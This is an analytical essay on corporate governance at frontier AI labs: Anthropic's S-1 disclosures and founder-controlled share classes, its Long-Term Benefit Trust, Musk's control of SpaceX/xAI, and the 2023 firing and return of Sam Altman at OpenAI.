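US securities rules require an S-1 to describe the material factors that make the shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts have held that a company can mislead buyers by describing something as a possibility after it has happened, so Anthropic had a legal reason to mention the break-ins.

The accounts are the most strictly checked part of Anthropic's filing. An independent accounting firm must audit them against published standards, so a buyer need not trust Amodei about last year's revenue. No comparable rule requires an independent evaluator to examine the safety claims. Securities and Exchange Commission staff review the filing and can ask for changes, but they do not vouch for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover page that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy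 or adequacy of this prospectus".

The threat of lawsuits gives investors some protection where auditors don't. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of shares can sue a company if its registration document contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. The directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the document said. In 1968 a federal court in New York rejected this defense from the underwriters of BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, because they had relied on its managers' answers without trying to verify them.

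The law is more lenient about opinions than about statements of fact. In 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Much of what matters for AI safety is opinion of this kind. If a lab says it believes its safeguards are adequate, a court would consider whether the lab meant it and whether it hid any awkward evidence. Investors still have to judge for themselves whether the belief is correct.

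### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI chose to put off the scrutiny that comes with going public. On 11 September 2026, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad time to go public, and ruled out a share sale that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wanted freedom to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business". He had given much the same reason in 2023. Three days before the interview, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

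Safety may well have been a real reason, but OpenAI had others. By June it was already leaning towards 2027, according to a New York Times report that Ma cites. A leading consideration then was the share sale of SpaceX, whose price had jumped and then fallen quickly. OpenAI could also afford to wait. It had raised more than $120 billion in its last private round and was in early talks about another, at a valuation above $1.2 trillion. Because OpenAI gave up so little by waiting, the decision is weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

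The delay also leaves outsiders with less information. Staying private shields OpenAI from pressure by public shareholders, but it also means the company doesn't have to publish a document like Anthropic's, with audited accounts and statements about risk that buyers could sue over. Until it files one, the public has to rely more on what Altman chooses to say in interviews.

### Are these checks enough?

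A defender of the present system could fairly say that investors in Anthropic rely on institutional checks, namely disclosure, liability and due diligence, as well as on trust in Amodei. The disclosure process has already put the break-ins and the training delay into a document that carries legal liability, and the underwriters, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, could lose money and reputation if that document misleads people. The same process would apply under any chief executive, so this part of the assurance does not depend on the founder.

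But these checks work best against deception that costs investors money. Damages depend on how far the shares fall and can't exceed what investors paid for them, so they could be a tiny fraction of the harm to the public. A lawsuit also comes after the harm has happened, and a company can comply with the law by honestly telling investors that its product might kill them. The State of AI argued before the filing that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, which is a serious flaw if the worst outcome is human extinction.

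Shareholders who read the warnings and want more caution can sell their shares, but they have little power to change the management because the founders hold special voting stock. Private investors can negotiate harder, but their due diligence depends on asking the right questions, which the backers of Theranos and FTX failed to do.

Underwriters could ask a third-party evaluator for a letter on a lab's safety claims, based on access to the lab's test records. This would not require a new law. Underwriters already ask accountants for a similar "comfort letter", which covers financial figures in the prospectus that the formal audit does not. The safety letter would cost very little compared with a share sale that investors expected to raise up to $100 billion. If buyers later sued, it would also help the underwriters show that they had not just taken the founder's word.

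## Dependence on founders and who can remove them

Anyone who relies on a founder's word has to ask how long the founder will stay and who could remove him if he stopped deserving trust. A company that would suffer badly without its founder has a reason to make him hard to remove, but doing so makes outsiders depend more on his staying honest and careful. SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares to the public in 2026, so anyone can now read how each has dealt with this tradeoff.

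### Managing key-person risk

Boards usually keep a succession plan, which names someone who could take over in an emergency and others who could be ready in a few years. Companies also buy key-person insurance, which pays them if an important employee dies or becomes too ill to work. Investors sometimes negotiate contract terms that depend on a particular person staying. In many private investment funds, if a named partner leaves, the managers must stop making new investments until the investors approve a replacement.

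These tools protect money better than they protect safety. Insurance pays nothing if a founder resigns or changes her mind, and no payout would help people who had relied on her judgment. A succession plan works only if the successor is as careful as she was, which outsiders can rarely judge beforehand. The contract clause is easier to adapt, because a government or large customer could require a lab to give independent evaluators fresh access whenever its chief executive changes. Outsiders would then have a check on the lab when they could no longer rely on the founder.

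### What losing a leader costs

Ordinary departures are poor evidence of how much a leader matters, because boards often fire chief executives when a company is already in trouble. Economists have therefore studied sudden deaths, which are seldom related to the business. They take the change in the company's share price after the death and subtract the change they would expect from the overall market's movement. The remainder shows how much investors valued the dead executive compared with the likely replacement.

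Johnson, Magee, Nagarajan and Newman (1985) found in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* that share prices tended to rise when a founder died suddenly and to fall when another chief executive did. Salas (2010), in *Entrenchment, Governance, and the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, found a rise of 6.8% when the executive had served for more than ten years and the shares had done poorly over the last three years. Investors apparently thought that these companies needed a new leader but had no way to get one, so part of the rise measures what keeping the old one had cost shareholders.

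In *What Death Can Tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) compared share price reactions to executives' sudden deaths with the executives' pay, and found that those whose deaths hurt the share price more had been paid more. They estimated that a chief executive keeps about 65% of the extra value he creates. Shareholders may therefore lose less from the death of a gifted leader than his abilities would suggest, because they also stop paying him.

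In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used Danish records, rather than share prices, to compare companies' results when the chief executive was in hospital with results under the same person at other times. Profitability fell during these absences, while hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The drop was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people, and frontier labs fit both descriptions. However, most of the Danish companies were small or medium-sized, and a lab with thousands of employees may cope better.

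These studies measure value to shareholders, which can move in the opposite direction from safety. If a founder had been holding back profitable but dangerous releases, the share price might rise after his death even though the public was less safe.

### Musk and SpaceX

SpaceX, xAI's parent company, calls itself "highly dependent" on Musk, its founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share, the kind sold to the public, has one vote, and each Class B share has ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk. As long as he holds most of the Class B votes, he controls the board majority and cannot be removed without his consent.

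News reports have given different figures for Elon Musk's share of the vote at SpaceX, which may be because there are several ways to calculate it. The cover page of the company's June amendment has blanks for several percentages. One counts all his shares, another assumes that the underwriters sell extra stock, and a third counts only his Class B shares. A figure from before the sale would differ from all of them.

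Suppose a founder owns all 40 of a company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and other people own its 60 Class A shares, which carry one. He has 400 of 460 votes, or 87%. If the company sells ten new Class A shares, he has 85%, which hardly affects his power. The two classes vote together on most shareholder matters, including who fills the minority of board seats that Class B does not control. He would still have a majority of those votes if his Class B shares made up just over one eleventh of the company's shares.

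Critics complained that the filing left out the departures of xAI's co-founders. Twelve people, including Musk, founded xAI in 2023, and half had left by mid-February 2026, within days of its merger with SpaceX. People leave start-ups for many reasons, so the departures don't show that xAI became less safe. But they do show a weakness in relying on one famous person. Anyone who trusted xAI because of Musk would have seen no reason to reconsider while he remained, even though many of the people who had built its models had left.

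### How Anthropic's founders keep control

Anthropic spread control more widely. On 18 November 2026, it sold shares at $83 each in an offering that raised $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026), more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the pricing, describes five classes of stock, of which only Classes A and N give their owners a share of the company's value.

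| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
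| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most shareholder questions, including who fills the board seats that the trust does not control. A company called the Founder LLC holds the single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that selling new stock cannot dilute the LLC's 50.1% of that vote. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

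Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but control half the general vote.

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has no say in how the LLC votes, although he has been at Anthropic since it began and the company still calls him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Mann signed a letter from AI insiders to the US government in July 2026. Anyone reassured by his being a co-founder would have been relying on someone without a founder's vote.

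No single founder controls the Class F share. Four of the seven must agree on how to use its votes; otherwise, they split the way the Class A votes do. Suppose each founder had an independent one-in-five chance of backing a reckless proposal, such as a merger with a careless rival. The chance that at least four would back it is about 3%, compared with 20% if one founder decided alone. The real protection is weaker because the founders chose one another, have worked together for years, and include a brother and sister, so their decisions are not independent.

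The protection also weakens as founders leave. Class F lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. With three left, two of them, possibly the Amodeis, could control half the general vote, and the chance of a reckless decision in the same example would rise to about 10%. Dina also reports that the founders can name ranked successors in confidence, so outsiders can't judge the people who might replace them.

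After Class F, Anthropic plans to split its board into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once commonly used staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can replace only some of the directors each year. Ordinary shareholders would have more say than they do now, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

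### The trust that chooses most of the board

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to protect its public purpose from financial pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The trust's power to choose directors grew in stages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained, and now covers four of the seven board seats.

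The trustees choose directors and give advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's S-1, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. For most decisions that seems true only indirectly, since the trustees would need directors willing to block the decision.

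The trustees' right to information is also limited. loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. These warnings would help the trustees prevent a sale of the company or its technology. They would help less if staff cut a safety test short, because the trustees might hear about it only from a director or employee.

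By late October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety, though Stubbs, who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security, should be able to question technical evidence.

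The trustees own no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Bernanke joined. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they consult the company about new members. Turnover has been quick. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put more pressure on the arrangement.

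The trust can lose influence through an empty board seat, without anyone changing the rules. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. For at least four months, the trust had therefore chosen only three of the six remaining directors, although it had the right to a majority. If those three had disagreed with the other three about releasing a model, Amodei would have broken the tie as chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest.

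### Who can change or end the trust

Before the share sale, according to loops, Anthropic's charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. But the separate trust agreement let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* described this route in 2023, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that it left the trustees with little real power. Outsiders couldn't determine whether it did because the agreement was secret.

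*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its S-1 in October 2026. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Public shareholders hold less than half of the general vote, so they cannot form a supermajority without the founders.

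The new arrangement protects the trust from investors who want faster profits, but much less from the founders, whom the trust most needs to supervise. The employees' role is a real obstacle, since the founders would have to persuade many people, some of whom joined because they worried about AI, and the argument would probably become public. But employees also work for the founders, and many own shares that could gain value from a risky release. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so those who leave for another lab in protest give up their vote.

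### When a chief executive breaks a promise

Suppose Musk and Amodei have each promised outside evaluators a month with every new model before its release. A rival is about to launch, so each orders a release after only one week of evaluation.

At both companies, staff and evaluators would know first, but the evaluators might have signed confidentiality agreements, and employees might fear for their jobs. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The committee could ask for the test records, but it would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

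SpaceX's directors could object, but Musk chooses most of them and could replace any who did. Anthropic's board could reverse Amodei's order or dismiss him. If the directors did nothing, the trustees could remove the majority they had chosen and appoint people who would act. The founders could not use their 50.1% to overrule the trust without the employees' help, because Class F does not vote on the trust's directors.

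| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it first? | Staff and evaluators | Staff and evaluators |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | In practice, only Musk | The board |
| Who chooses most of the board? | Musk | The trust |
| Who can overrule them? | Nobody inside the company | The founders and employees together |

Anthropic's advantage is greatest once the facts are known. If nobody tells the directors, both companies depend on the chief executive's honesty. Even a well-informed trust might take weeks to replace directors, and the model would already be on sale. Anthropic could withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but could not undo any harm from those weeks.

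Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law also lets its shareholders sue directors who fail to balance profit with the public purpose. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so about 24,100 shares would have been enough at the offering price. But courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved the decision, so a suit over one shortened test would probably fail.

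Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) gives the public some information directly. The company plans to publish one every year, and this one closes with a commentary from the trust. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". An annual report can help the public judge the company's general direction, but it would come too late to stop the release in this example.

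### Does founder control protect safety?

Founders who care about safety can use their votes to resist shareholders who don't. A fund that disliked Anthropic's decision to delay training a model, for example, could not vote out Amodei. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and money, hold mainly non-voting stock. Without such protection, a founder who promised to accept lower profits might lose his job for keeping the promise.

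This kind of control has not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because strong companies find it easier to demand special voting rights. The figures also cover only investors' returns, so they don't show whether founders use their freedom to be careful.

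Founders who control the votes still face other kinds of pressure. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. The founders could therefore lose money they need for the next model, and outsiders cannot tell how close they are to losing it. Competition can also constrain them. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. If he is right, the founders do not plan to use the power their votes give them to slow down alone.

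The opposite worry is that nobody can correct a founder who changes or was never as careful as people thought. This is a serious problem at SpaceX, where one person chooses most of the directors meant to supervise him. Anthropic has reduced it by requiring several founders to agree and by letting the trust choose most of the board. But Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on the nominating committee. Anthropic can put one of its own executives there because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from the rule that such committees be independent.

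At the same company, founder control can keep shareholders from weakening safety if the founders are careful, but it can also make the founders hard to overrule or remove if they aren't. Outsiders who don't know whether the founders are careful should prefer Anthropic's structure to SpaceX's, because it leaves someone other than the chief executive able to act. They should still want Anthropic's trustees to have a stronger right to information.

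### The founders' promise to give away their wealth

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offering price, a founder's 240 million shares would be worth about $19.9 billion. A founder who kept the pledge would give away about $15.9 billion and keep $4 billion. Few people make sacrifices of that size, so keeping the pledge would be good evidence that a founder wants more than personal wealth.

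A pledge to give away 80% of her shares would change a founder's incentives less than it first appears. Suppose that skipping a safety test would raise the value of her shares by 30, while the risk of exposure would lower it by 9 on average. She gains 21 by skipping it. After giving away 80% of her shares, she stands to gain 6 and lose 1.8, so she is still 4.2 better off. A founder with no scruples would skip the test in either case, so the pledge could only affect one who has some. For example, a founder who would refuse to skip the test for a gain of 10, but not for 21, would skip it before the gift and run it afterwards.

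Giving shares away may also leave some of the temptation in place. A founder who gives shares to a charity she cares about still wants their price to rise, because a higher price gives the charity more to spend.

The founders would give up very little power by giving away their shares. Lichtenberg notes that Class F would let them keep their say even if they gave away 98% of them, and according to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei the irrevocable right to vote it. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) warned that people who control a company while owning little of it bear only a small part of the cost of their mistakes. The founders would move closer to that position as they gave their shares away. This could be an advantage if a founder puts safety first, because she would lose less money from a costly delay.

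Officers and directors of a listed US company must report gifts of its shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days. The public will therefore be able to track what at least Dario and Daniela Amodei give away, without waiting for the founders' own account of whether they have kept the pledge.

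## The firing and return of Sam Altman

Altman has never held special voting shares like those of Musk or Anthropic's founders. OpenAI's directors could dismiss him by a majority vote, and he often said in public that this power was important, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* (2025). They dismissed him on 17 November 2023, and he was chief executive again within five days. The episode is the clearest test so far of whether a board can act once it no longer trusts the head of a frontier lab.

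### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, four of OpenAI's six board members signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The four were Sutskever, the AI policy expert Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats.

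OpenAI announced the decision on Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" and that this had hindered the directors' work. It gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Shares in Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, fell by 1.7%, as Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*.

An internal memo that leaked on Saturday attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications", not to malfeasance or the company's safety practices, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*. Meanwhile, Altman was running what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his San Francisco house with lawyers, investors and a crisis-communications manager, according to Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) in *The New Yorker*.

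That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. This would have solved the directors' problem by replacing one trusted founder with another. Sutskever described the talks under oath in October 2025, in testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

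By Sunday Murati was working to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. When Altman texted Murati at about 2:30 on Monday morning to ask how things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

Later on Monday, a letter became public in which OpenAI employees threatened to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. More than 750 people signed the letter within days. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

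The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard.

### What the directors knew and what they checked

Toner gave her reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By her account, he had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but the four directors eventually decided that they could no longer believe him.

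A person close to the board told Axios that no single incident had led to the firing. The directors had experienced a series of small episodes and seen a pattern. That kind of evidence is hard to present to other people, because an outsider who heard about any one episode could reasonably have accepted Altman's explanation.

Some allegations were also much easier to confirm than others. The examples below come from sworn testimony and from Mowshowitz's summary of Keach Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

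| Allegation about Altman | Who could confirm it | Known checks |
|---|---|---|
| He launched ChatGPT without telling the board | The directors themselves | They needed none |
| He claimed safety approval for three additions to GPT-4 | The joint safety board, which reviewed models before release | Toner found that it had approved only one |
| He told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board | McCauley | She had said no such thing |
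| He told Murati that lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Jason Kwon, then general counsel | Murati asked Kwon, but Sutskever did not |
| He lost his earlier job at the start-up incubator Y Combinator for similar behaviour | Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive who had spoken to Murati about it | Sutskever did not ask Lightcap |

The directors could establish the first three without relying on anyone's opinion of Altman. The last two appeared in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had compiled at the independent directors' request. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memo named several people the directors might want to interview. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to them, he answered that it "didn't occur to me". He knew of no other director who had done so.

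Fifty-two pages from one source are weaker evidence than their length suggests. Suppose a director starts out thinking it equally likely that Altman habitually misled people and that he didn't, and that complaints like Murati's are three times as likely if he did. Her account raises the director's confidence that Altman habitually misled people to 75%, and more screenshots chosen by her add little. If two more witnesses independently told similar stories, that confidence would reach 96%. If they contradicted her, the director would have learned of the conflict before voting.

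The directors had their own experiences and Murati's to draw on, so their case was stronger than the memo alone. Sutskever did not send Altman the memo because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the board's discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". That fear may have been reasonable, since a chief executive who learns of an inquiry can put pressure on witnesses. But the secrecy also meant that nobody tested the allegations against Altman's answers, which could have strengthened the directors' case.

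Sutskever later said in his deposition that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that a secondhand report should lead to further investigation.

Murati's handling of GPT-4 Turbo is an example of a check that worked. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that, according to her testimony, Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review the model. She asked Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the review. The check worked because a senior employee verified what Altman had said, which no director was in a position to do.

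### Why the power to dismiss him was not enough

The board controlled Altman's job but not the money or the people that OpenAI needed. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had the cash to employ the entire staff, and Nadella said publicly on the Friday Altman was fired that a long-term agreement already gave Microsoft everything it needed from OpenAI. His job offer made the staff's threat to quit believable, because they could follow Altman without risking their careers. If they had left, the directors would have governed a company with almost no employees.

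According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Her apparent willingness to let the company collapse made legal sense, since the board's first duty was to humanity, but it gave employees a strong reason to side with Altman. Sutskever disagreed with her, and the divided board could not hold out for long against employees who were ready to leave.

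Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been valued at $29 billion in April 2023 and was exploring a sale of existing shares at $80 billion to $90 billion. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares, and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned and a 20% chance if he did not. His return would raise her expected proceeds by $1.4 million, whatever she thought of his honesty. Many employees surely admired him, but the share sale makes the 750 signatures weaker evidence that they trusted him.

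The letter was not entirely spontaneous either. In the texts that Field describes, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board.

Murati's support for Altman's return did the board great damage. She had supplied much of the evidence against him, and the directors were counting on her support, but they stayed quiet about their reasons largely to protect her, in Mowshowitz's account. When they asked her to replace Altman, they did not tell her why they were firing him. By early Monday they had gone through their reasons with her, and she still wanted him back. She later testified that she had pressed them for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising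 that her own choice would decide it.

The directors' silence also let Altman's side explain the firing first. One of his advisers, Chris Lehane, insisted that effective altruists had staged a coup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. The directors could have answered with their examples, but the screenshots would have exposed Murati, and the directors had not confirmed some of the other claims.

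The board's chance to fire Altman came about partly by accident. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year but thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Mowshowitz counts nine directors at an earlier stage and says that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. Altman's public assurance that the board could fire him was much weaker than it sounded, because for part of that period the directors would probably never have agreed to do it.

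### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors insisted on an investigation of the allegations and on a new board independent enough to oversee it. During the negotiations, Altman texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". The new board consisted of those three. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*.

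Altman helped choose the new directors, so outsiders had to trust people he had wanted for the job. His role does not prove that the directors favoured him. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, although McCauley had earlier worried that Taylor deferred to Altman.

WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings that was a few paragraphs long. The lawyers found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. They concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. In the lawyers' view, the board was within its rights to dismiss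 him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to fire him is compatible with either decision, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read the finding more broadly, to mean that the directors should not have fired him. The lawyers also concluded that the public statement of 17 November accurately gave the board's reasons. The summary does not include a finding on whether Altman had misled the directors, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

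The finding about product safety means only that the directors did not fire Altman over a belief that a particular model was dangerous. Several of the alleged falsehoods still concerned safety reviews, and the directors believed they could not oversee the development of powerful AI if they could not trust what Altman told them. If a chief executive misreports which models have passed review, the board loses its assurance about safety even if the models are all harmless.

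OpenAI never published a full report of the investigation, and *The New Yorker* found in April 2026 that the investigation had not produced a written one, as Tech Brew noted. WilmerHale briefed the new directors several times, and they then declared their full confidence in Altman. Nobody outside the company could check that conclusion against the evidence, so OpenAI was asking people to take the new board's word that Altman could be trusted.

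### Testimony and verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

More of the evidence became public because Musk, a competitor, sued. His 2024 lawsuit accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had given money to support. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and dealt at length with the events of November 2023.

Sutskever told the court on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her. She described her complaints as "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported Toner on one point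 by saying the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without consulting it.

All three witnesses had interests that could have biased their testimony. Sutskever and Murati run companies that compete with OpenAI. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him. However, Sutskever repeated his accusation even though he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI at the time and stood to lose a lot if his testimony damaged the company. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo is also persuasive, because it describes a specific conversation with a named colleague who could contradict her if it were false.

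Altman has given a different explanation, telling *The New Yorker* that the criticism came from his tendency, especially early in his career, "to be too much of a conflict avoider". Someone who avoids conflict might well make incompatible promises to two executives without planning to deceive either. That would reflect better on his character, but it would not help a director who needed accurate information.

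On 18 May a nine-person jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. It found unanimously that he had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jury found only that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported that finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Nor did it decide whether Altman was honest, although Musk's lawyers had attacked his credibility in cross-examination (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Altman's supporters therefore cannot fairly cite the result as a vindication of his character. His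 critics can cite sworn testimony, but no court has ruled that it is true.

### Was the reversal right?

Mowshowitz believes the directors had good grounds to fire Altman but did it badly. In his view, Altman won because he was willing to let OpenAI fall apart and the directors were not. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, a founder with enough support from staff and investors can defeat a board that has the legal power to remove him and good reason to do so.

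Many people thought the board had handled the dismissal poorly and the company was right to reverse it. In their letter, staff criticized "the process" the board had followed, and Murati, who knew the allegations better than almost anyone, did not think they justified Altman's removal. Even Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Employees can hardly be expected to accept their chief executive's removal when they are given no example of what he did wrong.

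Critics of the firing process are right about its flaws, but their argument supports a new inquiry more than immediate reinstatement. When an appeal court finds that a trial was unfair, it often orders another trial. OpenAI took Altman back on 21 November and hired WilmerHale to investigate on 8 December. By then, a finding against him would have caused a second crisis, and the directors responsible for acting on it had just joined a company whose staff had threatened to leave if he did not return.

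The dismissal would have been more likely to last if the board had handled it better. If the directors had interviewed Kwon and the others, secured Murati's agreement and published three or four confirmed examples, some employees would have hesitated to sign the letter. But Microsoft would still have wanted to protect its investment, and the share sale would still have depended on the company being stable. Altman's support and the board's mistakes each made the other more damaging to the board, and one episode cannot show which mattered more.

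### OpenAI's board since the 2025 agreements

OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had reviewed the plan for about a year. Under the resulting agreements, the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company.

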